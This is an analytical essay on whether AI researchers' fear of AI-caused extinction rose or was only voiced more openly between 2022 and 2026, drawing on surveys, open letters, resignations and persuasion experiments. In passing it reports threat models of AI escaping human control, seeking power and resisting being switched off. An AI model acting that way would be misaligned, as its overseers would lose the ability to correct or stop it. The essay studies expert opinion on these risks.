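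Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, also backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". He was speaking in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. Reuters described the video in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

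These statements were new, but most of the concern behind them was not. Christiano had written about the dangers of AI with Amodei in 2016, and in April 2023 he published a 22% estimate for the chance of an AI takeover. His view of how soon the danger could arrive does seem to have changed. Hubinger co-wrote an influential paper in 2019 on how AI systems could acquire goals their designers never intended. Nanda has worked on AI safety for years. A 10% estimate from any of them tells us something about what specialists think, but it would be a mistake to count them as newly concerned.

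Coxon's reason for resigning from Anthropic is less clear. He may have come to see AI as more dangerous, or he may have considered it just as dangerous all along and given up hope that working at a cautious company would help.

Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda all appear on the July list, so the September warnings are not independent of it. The July list also overlaps with the 2023 extinction statement, so adding up the signatories of both counts some people twice. At least five of the 20 people whom the organisers displayed first in July 2026 had signed the earlier statement: Amodei, Anca Dragan, John Schulman, Dawn Song and Wojciech Zaremba.

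Their risk estimates also deserve little weight as measurements. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". The difference between Nanda's "at least 10%" and Amodei's 10% to 25% is probably not meaningful.

### How public concern can rise while beliefs stay the same

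The organisers of the 2023 statement believed that many people were keeping quiet. In its preface, the Center for AI Safety described severe risks from AI as difficult to talk about, and said it hoped to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who took them seriously, meaning that everyone would know about these experts and know that everyone else did too. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* also expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

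Suppose that 30 researchers in a department of 100 are privately worried about extinction. Five will say so whatever their colleagues think. Ten will speak up only if they believe at least 10% of the department agrees, and the other 15 only if they believe at least 20% does. At first everybody thinks only the five outspoken researchers are worried, so the rest stay silent. Then a famous scientist signs a letter, and people now guess that 10% of the department is worried. Ten more speak up. With 15 now speaking, the guess rises to 20%, and the last 15 join in. The number of researchers voicing concern has grown sixfold without anyone becoming more worried, and a confidential survey would have found 30 worried researchers at every stage.

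This can happen only if people underestimate how many colleagues agree with them, which is plausible given how badly natural language processing researchers misjudged each other's opinions in 2022. *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, by Harici, also reports Coxon's claim that senior people at AI companies are cautious in public but voice the same fears as he does in private. This is one person's account of other people's conversations, and it doesn't fit everyone, since Amodei had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier.

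Some of the July 2026 signatories were trying to set off this process. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every laboratory, in both China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

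The AI Impacts results for 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation quite well. Public warnings became much more prominent between the two surveys, while the average estimate of the risk of extinction hardly moved. But the surveys can't show that the people who signed the warnings had held the same views all along, because there were too few of them to change the average detectably. If all 350 signatories of May 2023 had been among the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts tried to reach that year, and each had raised their estimate by 50 percentage points, the average for the whole group would have gone up by 350/20,000 × 50, or about 0.9 points, far less than the survey's 3.8-point margin of error.

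Although people had become more open by 2026, some still withheld their names. Of the 1,134 people on the July list, 267 (nearly a quarter) signed anonymously, even though the text was mild and several of their bosses had signed it. They may have feared for their careers or not wanted strangers to contact them. A count of named signatories would have missed them.

### Public rejections

Researchers who think the warnings are wrong have less reason to organise a letter, but some have spoken out. The most prominent is LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta and later founded AMI Labs. Scribner reports his view that any estimate of the risk is a wild guess, but that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This contradicts the May 2023 statement, which puts the two risks side by side. LeCun has the same scientific standing as Hinton and Bengio, so we can't settle the question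 by comparing their prestige.

Other critics worried about different harms. Margaret Mitchell, who later ignored the AI Impacts invitation, replied to the March 2023 letter together with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that talk of hypothetical future systems distracted from the damage companies were already doing with existing ones. They were concerned about AI, but a count of people worried about extinction would not have included them.

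Sceptics also collected signatures. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter calling AI a force for good and not an existential threat, which more than 1,300 people signed. That was nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement when it came out, but a small fraction of the more than 30,000 who signed the March letter. Which side seems to have had more support in 2023 therefore depends on which warning the BCS letter is compared with.

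### Pressure to speak and pressure to stay quiet

Commercial motives could lead people to exaggerate or play down AI's dangers in public. A company that warns its product might end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, and may encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused some big technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

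This suspicion is reasonable for executives, but it explains Coxon's behaviour much less well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. Giving up that money is a good reason to think he meant what he said, though it doesn't make him right about AI. Employees in the Palisade videos also insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, but a denial is weaker evidence because it requires no sacrifice.

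Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Those who own shares could lose money if a warning leads to strict regulation. People in the videos said AI laboratories celebrate staff who build new models more than staff who urge caution. Warnings employees give despite these incentives are better evidence of concern than statements that please an employer.

By that standard, the July 2026 signatures are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, so an ambitious employee there had little to fear from signing and might even have felt awkward refusing. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had also signed.

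Meta's apparent shift toward signing is partly due to hiring, at least at the top of the company. *Statement on AI Extinction* noted at the time that no Meta executives signed in May 2023. By 28 July 2026, 62 Meta employees had signed. Song, one of the most senior of the 62, had already signed in 2023, when she was a professor at Berkeley. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, came from OpenAI in 2025.

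### How to tell a change of mind from greater openness

The clearest way to test whether researchers are becoming more concerned or only more open about their concern would be to survey the same researchers confidentially over time. The survey would need to ask them to estimate the risk, guess the average colleague's estimate, and say whether they would sign a warning under their own name. If researchers are becoming more concerned, their own estimates should rise. If they are only becoming more open, those estimates should stay flat while their guesses about colleagues and their willingness to sign increase. Both changes could happen at once, and the survey would show how much of each there was.

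Some people might hide their views even in a confidential survey. Social scientists address this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI is at least 10% likely to cause human extinction". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 30% agree when asked directly, around 10% of researchers are hiding their concern.

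But the method needs many respondents. If a sample the size of the 2023 AI Impacts survey were split in half, and the standard deviation were one statement, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The margin for a change between two such surveys would be about 10 points, so only a large shift in hidden concern would be detectable.

Neither method can show what researchers privately believed before ChatGPT. The best evidence of that is what they wrote at the time, such as Christiano's 2016 paper with Amodei or an old email. Later recollections are a poor substitute because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

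Some comments on the July list do express surprise. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who has spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist there, wrote that AI keeps advancing faster than she expects "no matter how often I update my predictions". Both had evidently changed their minds about how fast AI is moving, but neither said whether they now thought catastrophe was more likely.

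## Whether faster AI progress explains the changes

The simplest explanation for rising concern starts with reactions like Rahtz's shock and Chan's repeated surprise. A researcher sees an AI system do something she thought was years away. She then expects HLMI sooner and worries more, because that leaves less time to learn how to control it.

Faster AI progress explains well why researchers' AI timelines shortened in 2023. It had little effect on their answers about catastrophe, which hardly changed that year. By 2025 and 2026, however, some researchers cited the shortage of time as a main reason for their concern.

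### From ChatGPT to earlier forecasts

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 AI Impacts survey, most respondents said their area of AI had progressed more in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. The median respondent had five years' experience, and so was comparing roughly 2021 to 2023 with the two or three years before.

The forecasts that moved most also point to ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues list how much the forecast date for each of 32 tasks has changed since 2022, among respondents who named a year for a given probability. Eleven of these tasks involve language or speech, such as translating, transcribing, answering questions and writing fiction. Forecasts for those eleven moved an average of 2.7 years earlier, compared with 1.1 years for the other 21. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel or story moved six years earlier, and the one for giving good answers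 to questions with no settled answer moved five. The forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems didn't move.

Most of the individual estimates are noisy, and one of the larger shifts is unrelated to chatbots. Respondents expected a two-legged robot to outrun the fastest humans 3.5 years sooner. But the overall pattern is roughly what you would expect if a year of impressive language models had changed researchers' minds about timing.

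VentureBeat described researchers in the survey as surprised and "increasingly concerned" by AI's rapid progress. The shift in timelines supports the claim that they were surprised, but their answers about extinction were flat and so don't support an increase in concern.

### How near-term risk can rise by itself

Earlier timelines and a flat probability of extinction are compatible, because a risk by a certain date has two parts:

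probability of catastrophe by a date = probability of HLMI by that date × probability of catastrophe given HLMI

The formula assumes that only HLMI could cause the catastrophe and that it would do so soon after arriving. Both assumptions are too simple, but they make the arithmetic clear. The numbers in this table are invented and based on an assumed 90% chance that HLMI eventually arrives.

| | HLMI by 2045 | Catastrophe given HLMI | Catastrophe by 2045 | Catastrophe at any time |
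|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a surprising result | 20% | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| After: HLMI sooner, equally dangerous | 35% | 10% | 3.5% | 9% |
| After: HLMI sooner, more dangerous because there is less time to prepare | 35% | 14% | 4.9% | 12.6% |

In the second row, the researcher's estimate of the risk by 2045 rises from 2% to 3.5%, although she thinks HLMI is as dangerous as before. The increase gives her a good reason to feel more alarmed, but a survey that asked about extinction without giving a date would not detect it, because she would answer 9% both times.

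The third row shows the full chain of reasoning, in which less time to prepare makes HLMI itself more dangerous. In that case, the answer to the undated question should also rise, by 3.6 percentage points in this example.

Many public warnings are about the risk of catastrophe within a certain time. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Chivers reported that Paul Christiano's warning was about "the very near term". A researcher could start making statements like these because she now expects HLMI by 2030, even if her estimate of the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe has stayed at 10% for years.

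However, multiplying averages can give the wrong risk estimate. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that the uncertainties at each step may be linked, which would make the product of guessed probabilities misleading. In a survey, the change in average risk depends heavily on who changes their timelines. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2045 and puts the danger at 2% if it arrives, while a second gives 30% and 18%. Their average risk by 2045 is 2.8%. If the first researcher raises the chance of HLMI by 30 points, the average risk rises only to 3.1%. If the second does so instead, it rises to 5.5%, even though the average timeline forecast changes by the same amount in both cases.

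AI Impacts has released anonymised answers from both 2022 and 2023, so somebody could do this multiplication for each respondent who both forecast HLMI and answered the question about its long-run effects. The result would still depend on the 2022 answers about long-run effects, which look unusually pessimistic.

### Does the change from 2022 to 2023 fit?

The AI Impacts results fit the second row of the table well, because timelines shortened while estimates of extinction risk that specified no date stayed about the same.

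The third row fits much less well. Together, the two extinction questions make a rise of more than about 3 points unlikely. Researchers who feel short of time should also want more safety research, but support for it was only two points higher than in 2022. However, the share who considered Stuart Russell's problem of badly specified goals less valuable to work on *today* than other problems in AI fell by ten points. This AI Impacts question is the closest thing in the survey to a measure of urgency.

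A question with a deadline would have been a better test, but AI Impacts asked about extinction within 100 years only in 2023. Even a 2022 figure might not have helped much, because the HLMI forecast moved from 2060 to 2047, and both dates fall well within a century. Respondents evidently placed most of the danger within that period, since the 2023 mean for the 100-year version was only 1.8 points below the mean for the version with no date, which is within the margin of error of 2.1.

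A deadline of 2047 would have been more revealing. The 2023 forecast put the chance of HLMI by then at 50%. The 2022 forecast put it at 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which gives about 33% by 2047 with linear interpolation. If respondents in both years thought HLMI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, their estimate of a catastrophe by 2047 would have risen by half, from 3.3% to 5%. With only about 150 answers in 2022, that increase would have been hard to detect.

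So near-term concern probably rose between the two surveys, if respondents' answers about timing and danger were consistent with each other. This is an inference from their timelines, since nobody measured near-term concern.

### Why researchers might have stayed calm

The main evidence against this explanation is that respondents didn't come to see HLMI itself as riskier. When Grace and colleagues told them to assume that HLMI would exist, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was lower in 2023 than in 2022. Respondents also didn't become more convinced that AI would greatly speed up technological progress. AI Impacts asked how likely it is that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The median answer was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

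This may be because researchers learned much more from ChatGPT about what AI could do than about whether it would turn against people. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. Most respondents (82.3%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power, which is central to many arguments that AI could cause human extinction, was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance.

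The chatbots may even have reassured some people, because they were useful, mostly did as they were told, and usually understood what users meant by vague requests. That makes Russell's warning seem less pressing, and the share of respondents who ranked his problem among the most important in the field did fall. But the share who dismissed the problem also fell, so the survey only weakly supports this explanation. AI Impacts did not ask whether chatbots had made anyone feel safer.

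There is no sign that progress made some researchers much more concerned and others much less, which could have spread out the answers while leaving the average flat. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points in both years for the general extinction question, and 29 points in both years for the question about losing control of AI. However, the 2022 samples were small, and some researchers could have exchanged views without changing the spread.

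### A 27-year forecast and a result within three years

Researchers had seen little AI progress by October 2023 compared with what followed. Grace and colleagues' survey that year included a new task, in which an AI system receives a list of famous open questions in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to settle one of them "without more input from humans". Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing this by about 2050, 27 years away, which made it the most distant of the survey's 39 tasks. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years sooner.

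AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof, and that proof-checking software confirmed it.

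The task OpenAI gave its model was very close to the one the survey described. In an account quoted on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that it set the model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and that the agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started. It is less certain how far the agents worked without human input. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using OpenAI's Codex on closely related problems. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), by The Pioneer, reports OpenAI's position that neither its researchers nor its agents saw his work before it was released, although the company can't rule out that de-identified data from his sessions helped to improve its models.

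People at OpenAI were surprised too. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer.

One task out of 39 doesn't show that the 2023 forecasts were wrong in general, especially when it stands out because AI succeeded at it. The 27-year forecast was also for a 50% chance, so respondents gave some probability to a much earlier solution. But the result came 24 years ahead of the forecast, which is a much bigger surprise than anything in the year before the 2023 survey, and it came in mathematics, where ChatGPT had barely changed researchers' expectations. If surprising results shorten timelines, this one should have shortened them.

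Its effect on the second part of the formula is less clear. A proof about fluids is not direct evidence about whether people could control HLMI, but it might make HLMI seem more dangerous to researchers who conclude that AI will soon speed up its own development.

### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

Severin Field, who also ran the survey of 111 people, worked with Douglas and Krueger to interview 25 researchers about this worry in August and September 2025 (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

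Their reasons help show how faster progress could make HLMI itself seem more dangerous as well as nearer, which is the third row of the table. In 18 of the interviews, the researcher thought automated AI research would amplify every other risk. One scientist at a leading AI company called it "kind of like a superset worry". In 17, the researcher feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and that regulators and institutions would fall behind.

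One scientist at a leading company also made a forecast using a measurement from METR, a non-profit that tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The scientist took this length to be doubling about every four months, in which case "you can put it on a calendar". At that rate, agents would reach tasks that take a person 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings, or 20 months, in the spring of 2027.

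Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what evidence would change their minds. Five researchers mentioned demonstrations such as winning mathematics competitions, discovering new algorithms or training a model without human help. A PhD student doubted that the language models of 2025 could come up with groundbreaking ideas. The September 2026 proof is close to what some of them had asked for, so it would be worth interviewing the same 25 people again.

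Most researchers at the leading AI companies thought the path to automated AI research was clear, while several academics saw major obstacles. The people least worried about the risk were largely academics. A former company researcher attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". He said people inside the companies remember the objections of two and four years ago that turned out to be false.

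If he is right, this supports the idea that seeing progress makes people more concerned, since the people closest to it worry most. But there are other possible explanations for the divide. Believers leave universities to join the companies. Sceptical interviewees noted that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. An academic who talks about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one PhD student put it. Company leaders, by contrast, raise these worries themselves and encourage staff to discuss them, so their influence could explain the divide as much as seeing progress does.

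The divide may also be fairly new, or confined to a handful of companies. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among both academic and industry researchers. But the survey is weak evidence about the leading laboratories, so it could easily have missed the divide.

The finding that 20 out of 25 people hold this view can't be generalised to machine learning researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looking for authors and workshop participants who had worked on self-improving AI or related topics, and recruited ten of the 25 through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Field alone developed the categories of reasons, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to classify each person's overall position. The 20 also include people who doubt that progress will become explosive, since 16 of the 25 interviews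 contain technical objections to that idea. The study has no earlier interviews for comparison, so it can't show that anyone's concern had grown.

### The reasons people gave in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 gave similar reasons. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that in four years AI had gone from first understanding language to "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI there, expected new models to raise the stakes every couple of weeks and worried that safety efforts would not keep up. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that going slower would provide "much-needed time to make it go well".

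Carroll and Gao worry about HLMI arriving sooner and also about how little time there is to prepare. The 2023 survey gave little support to the second concern as an explanation, but that concern may have become more important since then, as AI research has come closer to being automated. However, the statement was about the pace of AI, so it attracted comments about pace. People are also better at giving reasons for a view than at knowing what caused it. Someone who had worried about AI for a decade could honestly cite the events of 2026 as her reason for signing.

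Opinion in the wider field may have moved in the same direction. Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI, which fits this explanation, but there is no earlier survey to compare it with. AI Impacts has yet to publish its 2024 results, but it conducted that round before most of this progress, so a new round using the same questions would be more informative. Researchers' average answer to the undated extinction question should stay near 16% if they only expect HLMI sooner, but rise if they also think there is too little time to make it safe.

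## Whether endorsements by senior researchers explain the changes

A researcher who watches AI improve still has to judge whether the improvement is dangerous. Many researchers in 2023 had given that question little thought, so they may have relied on the judgment of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other senior colleagues.

Endorsements by senior researchers may well explain why more researchers talked publicly about the risk after spring 2023. There is no sign that the endorsements raised the average estimate of that risk by October, although the AI Impacts survey could have missed a small effect. Hinton and Bengio say they changed their minds because of recent AI systems, so their endorsements were partly a result of faster progress.

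### The case for endorsements

Machine learning researchers could try ChatGPT themselves, so they didn't need Hinton to tell them what it could do. It is much harder to judge whether its successors might escape human control, and it is sensible for people who haven't studied that question to listen to colleagues they respect.

Before 2023, researchers could dismiss many of the people who warned about extinction as outsiders who didn't understand neural networks. They couldn't dismiss Hinton or Bengio this way, because both had helped invent the methods behind ChatGPT. Both were also casting doubt on their own life's work, which made their warnings more credible.

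An endorsement could work as evidence, because an expert who has looked into the danger and is worried gives others a reason to worry, even without explaining why. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous, meaning that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and an 80% chance that the risk is only 1%. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. Suppose she also thinks Hinton would be twice as likely to speak out if AI were very dangerous than if it weren't. When he speaks out, by Bayes' rule, her probability that AI is very dangerous rises from 20% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, and her overall estimate rises to 7.3%.

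That is a reasonable response to a respected colleague, but a rise of 2.5 points is well within the survey's margin of error. The survey had a good chance of detecting a change only if it was about 5 points or more. To raise her estimate by that much, she would have to think Hinton was about three and a half times as likely to speak out if the danger were real as if it were not.

Disagreement among experts weakens this effect. If she then hears Yann LeCun dismiss the risk, and thinks he would be half as likely to dismiss it if AI were very dangerous, her estimate returns to 4.8%. Researchers did hear both sides. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that neither LeCun nor Bengio quite agreed with Hinton, although Bengio had already signed the March letter. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio described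 many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", whose views were still very different from his.

An endorsement could also persuade researchers by giving them arguments they had not heard before. The speaker's fame would then matter only because it gets people to listen. The new arguments would probably change how researchers rate the problem of badly specified goals, and perhaps how much safety research they want.

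Finally, an endorsement could make it easier for researchers who were already worried to speak up. If so, public statements of concern should increase while answers to a confidential survey stay the same.

| How the endorsement works | What should change | What happened from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Probability of catastrophe, especially among people who had thought little about it | No rise in the average; no published comparison for people who had thought little |
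| Argument | Ratings of the problem of badly specified goals, support for safety research | Mixed changes in the ratings; support almost flat |
| Permission | Public statements and signatures | Public warnings became much more prominent |

The explanation that best fits the results is that endorsements by senior researchers made others feel freer to voice concern. But the results would look the same if a few famous researchers had changed their minds, the press had covered them heavily, and nobody else had reacted.

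### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their positions

Hinton had long believed that neural networks were inferior to the brain. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him: "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had expected this to take up to 50 years, but now tentatively predicted 5 to 20.

Hinton told Lazarus, who interviewed him for *The Spectator*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat before". He changed his mind because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. Google had published its results on PaLM in April 2022, two months before that year's AI Impacts survey began. Other researchers could read about the same ability a year before Hinton's warning, but it evidently didn't shock most of them the same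 way.

Hinton also gave a more general argument at a conference in May 2023. He said that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know a thousand times as much as a person, and that copies of a model can share what they learn: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (Sara Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, MIT Sloan School of Management). Fortune (2023) reports that he called this "a new and better form of intelligence".

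Hinton feared that somebody would let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that the systems would soon learn that more control helps with almost any goal. Most of this reasoning doesn't depend on GPT-4, because engineers have always been able to copy a neural network and AI safety researchers had made the point about control many years earlier. The new systems seem to have convinced him that these older points mattered.

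The date of Hinton's departure from Google is weak evidence of when he became worried. When he left, he said that leaving let him discuss the dangers of AI without it reflecting on Google. In June 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. He concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many called this one "just science fiction", so he was deliberately trying to make the subject respectable.

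In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the arguments, but writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that "reading the book had not changed my fundamental belief" that AI research was on a good path. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

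When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed by its command of language, which he calls "completely unexpected, for me and many others". GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had spent over two years on a method that might close the rest of the gap, so he shortened his forecast for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

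Other people's views also influenced Bengio, but later. He credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 with explaining that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman because computers can exchange information far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second. Bengio had already signed the March letter by then, so the talk can't have been what first persuaded him. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

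These recollections don't match perfectly. Bengio told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", which sounds more sudden than a search for mistakes followed by a month or two of growing respect. But in both versions he adjusted his views over the winter and spring, after the new systems appeared.

### Endorsement as a link in a chain

If Hinton and Bengio are right about their own reasons, AI progress could have affected other researchers in two ways:

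- **Through senior researchers:** faster AI progress → Hinton and Bengio become concerned → they warn publicly → other researchers become concerned or speak up.
- **Directly:** faster AI progress → other researchers become concerned or speak up.

Hinton and Bengio would probably not have issued their warnings in 2023 without recent AI systems, so endorsement is a step between AI progress and wider concern rather than a rival explanation. It is still uncertain how much the same systems would have worried other researchers if both men had kept quiet.

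Russell, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were writing about the dangers of AI well before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused their concern, although it probably helped them find an audience.

Bengio's story also suggests that AI progress and argument change minds much more together than separately. He knew Russell's arguments in 2019, and they came from a senior colleague, but he carried on as before. Suppose a researcher initially estimates the risk at 5%. An endorsement alone would raise the estimate to 6%, new AI systems alone would raise it to 7%, and both together would raise it to 12%. The separate effects account for only 3 points of the 7-point rise. The other 4 points require both causes, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

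### What the timing can show

The endorsements and the new AI systems both came between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, so the surveys measure only the combined effect of these and everything else that changed. A net change near zero could mean that nothing had an effect, or that endorsements raised the average estimate by 4 points while useful, well-behaved chatbots lowered it by 4.

The same problem arose again in 2026, when OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations and the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation both came in September. Comparing a survey from August with one from October could not have separated their effects.

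Estimates of extinction risk didn't rise between the surveys, so endorsements probably didn't have a large effect on the average by October 2023, unless something else offset it. They could still have had a small effect, like the 2.5 points in the example above, a large effect on a few people, or a slow effect. Bengio took months to change his mind even though he worked on the subject every day. Someone who heard Hinton on the radio in May might have needed longer than the five months before the survey.

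Most of the rise in support for safety research had happened by autumn 2019, so only earlier endorsements could have caused it. In January 2017, for example, many well-known AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles, which call for efforts to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Russell's book is a less likely explanation because it came out only in October 2019. Support also hardly grew after the much more dramatic warnings of 2023. This weakens the case that endorsements caused the earlier rise, although many of the people open to persuasion may already have been persuaded by then.

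Another test is possible with data AI Impacts has already released. If researchers deferred to Hinton, the estimates of people who had thought little about the subject should have risen more than those of people with settled views. The test would take almost no work, though the 2022 sample is so small that only a big difference would be detectable.

### Can arguments change researchers' minds?

The best evidence that they can comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, so they resemble the people AI Impacts surveyed a few months later. In each interview, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would resist being switched off. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, so these arguments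 were new to many of them.

Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. All of this happened before ChatGPT, so researchers could take the arguments seriously without first seeing a dramatic new system.

The 51% is probably too high as a measure of persuasion. People were answering the person who had interviewed them, there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could mean a new fear of extinction, a better understanding of the debate, or even greater scepticism. Timelines also seem to matter, because the interviewed researchers who accepted the arguments were more likely to think that human-level AI would ever arrive.

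Field turned the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into survey statements, then tested whether short readings changed researchers' agreement with them. The readings had no clear effect, but the groups were tiny, and a page or two of text is much weaker than a conversation in which the researcher can raise objections and hear replies.

The extract from Russell in Field's experiment supplied both a famous name and a set of reasons, so even a large effect would not have shown which one mattered. A small pilot study by Gates and a colleague has the same problem. They asked 28 authors from major machine learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety. The authors preferred those by machine learning researchers, which also tended to be more technical and less philosophical. Russell, the most famous of the writers, was not among the favourites, which suggests that fame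 alone doesn't persuade researchers.

Long arguments between people who already have firm opinions seem to do little to change their views. In April and May 2023, while Hinton was in the news, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a structured debate between people sceptical about AI risk and people concerned about it. At the end, the two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe still differed by roughly 20 percentage points.

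### A public event at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his talk of about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper by Kestin and Soares, compares answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

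Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range of probabilities, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 didn't move. The effect depended heavily on how much they already knew about the arguments:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
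| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten experts moved up. If each had been as likely to move up as the audience as a whole, there would have been only about a 2% chance of this result, so the experts were probably harder to persuade. But ten is a small sample, and the result is still compatible with about a quarter of such experts moving up.

It isn't clear which row would apply to machine learning researchers. "Expert" here means someone who says they know the arguments about extinction very well, which doesn't describe most people who publish at NeurIPS. Many of them know a lot about AI but little about these arguments, so they might react more like the newcomers. They might also be much quicker to spot a weak technical claim.

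The audience was self-selected, and there was no comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. No one measured whether the change lasted until the following week.

### Experiments on the public

Randomised experiments on the public are larger, but they mostly test messages about AI risk rather than who delivers them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about immediate harms.

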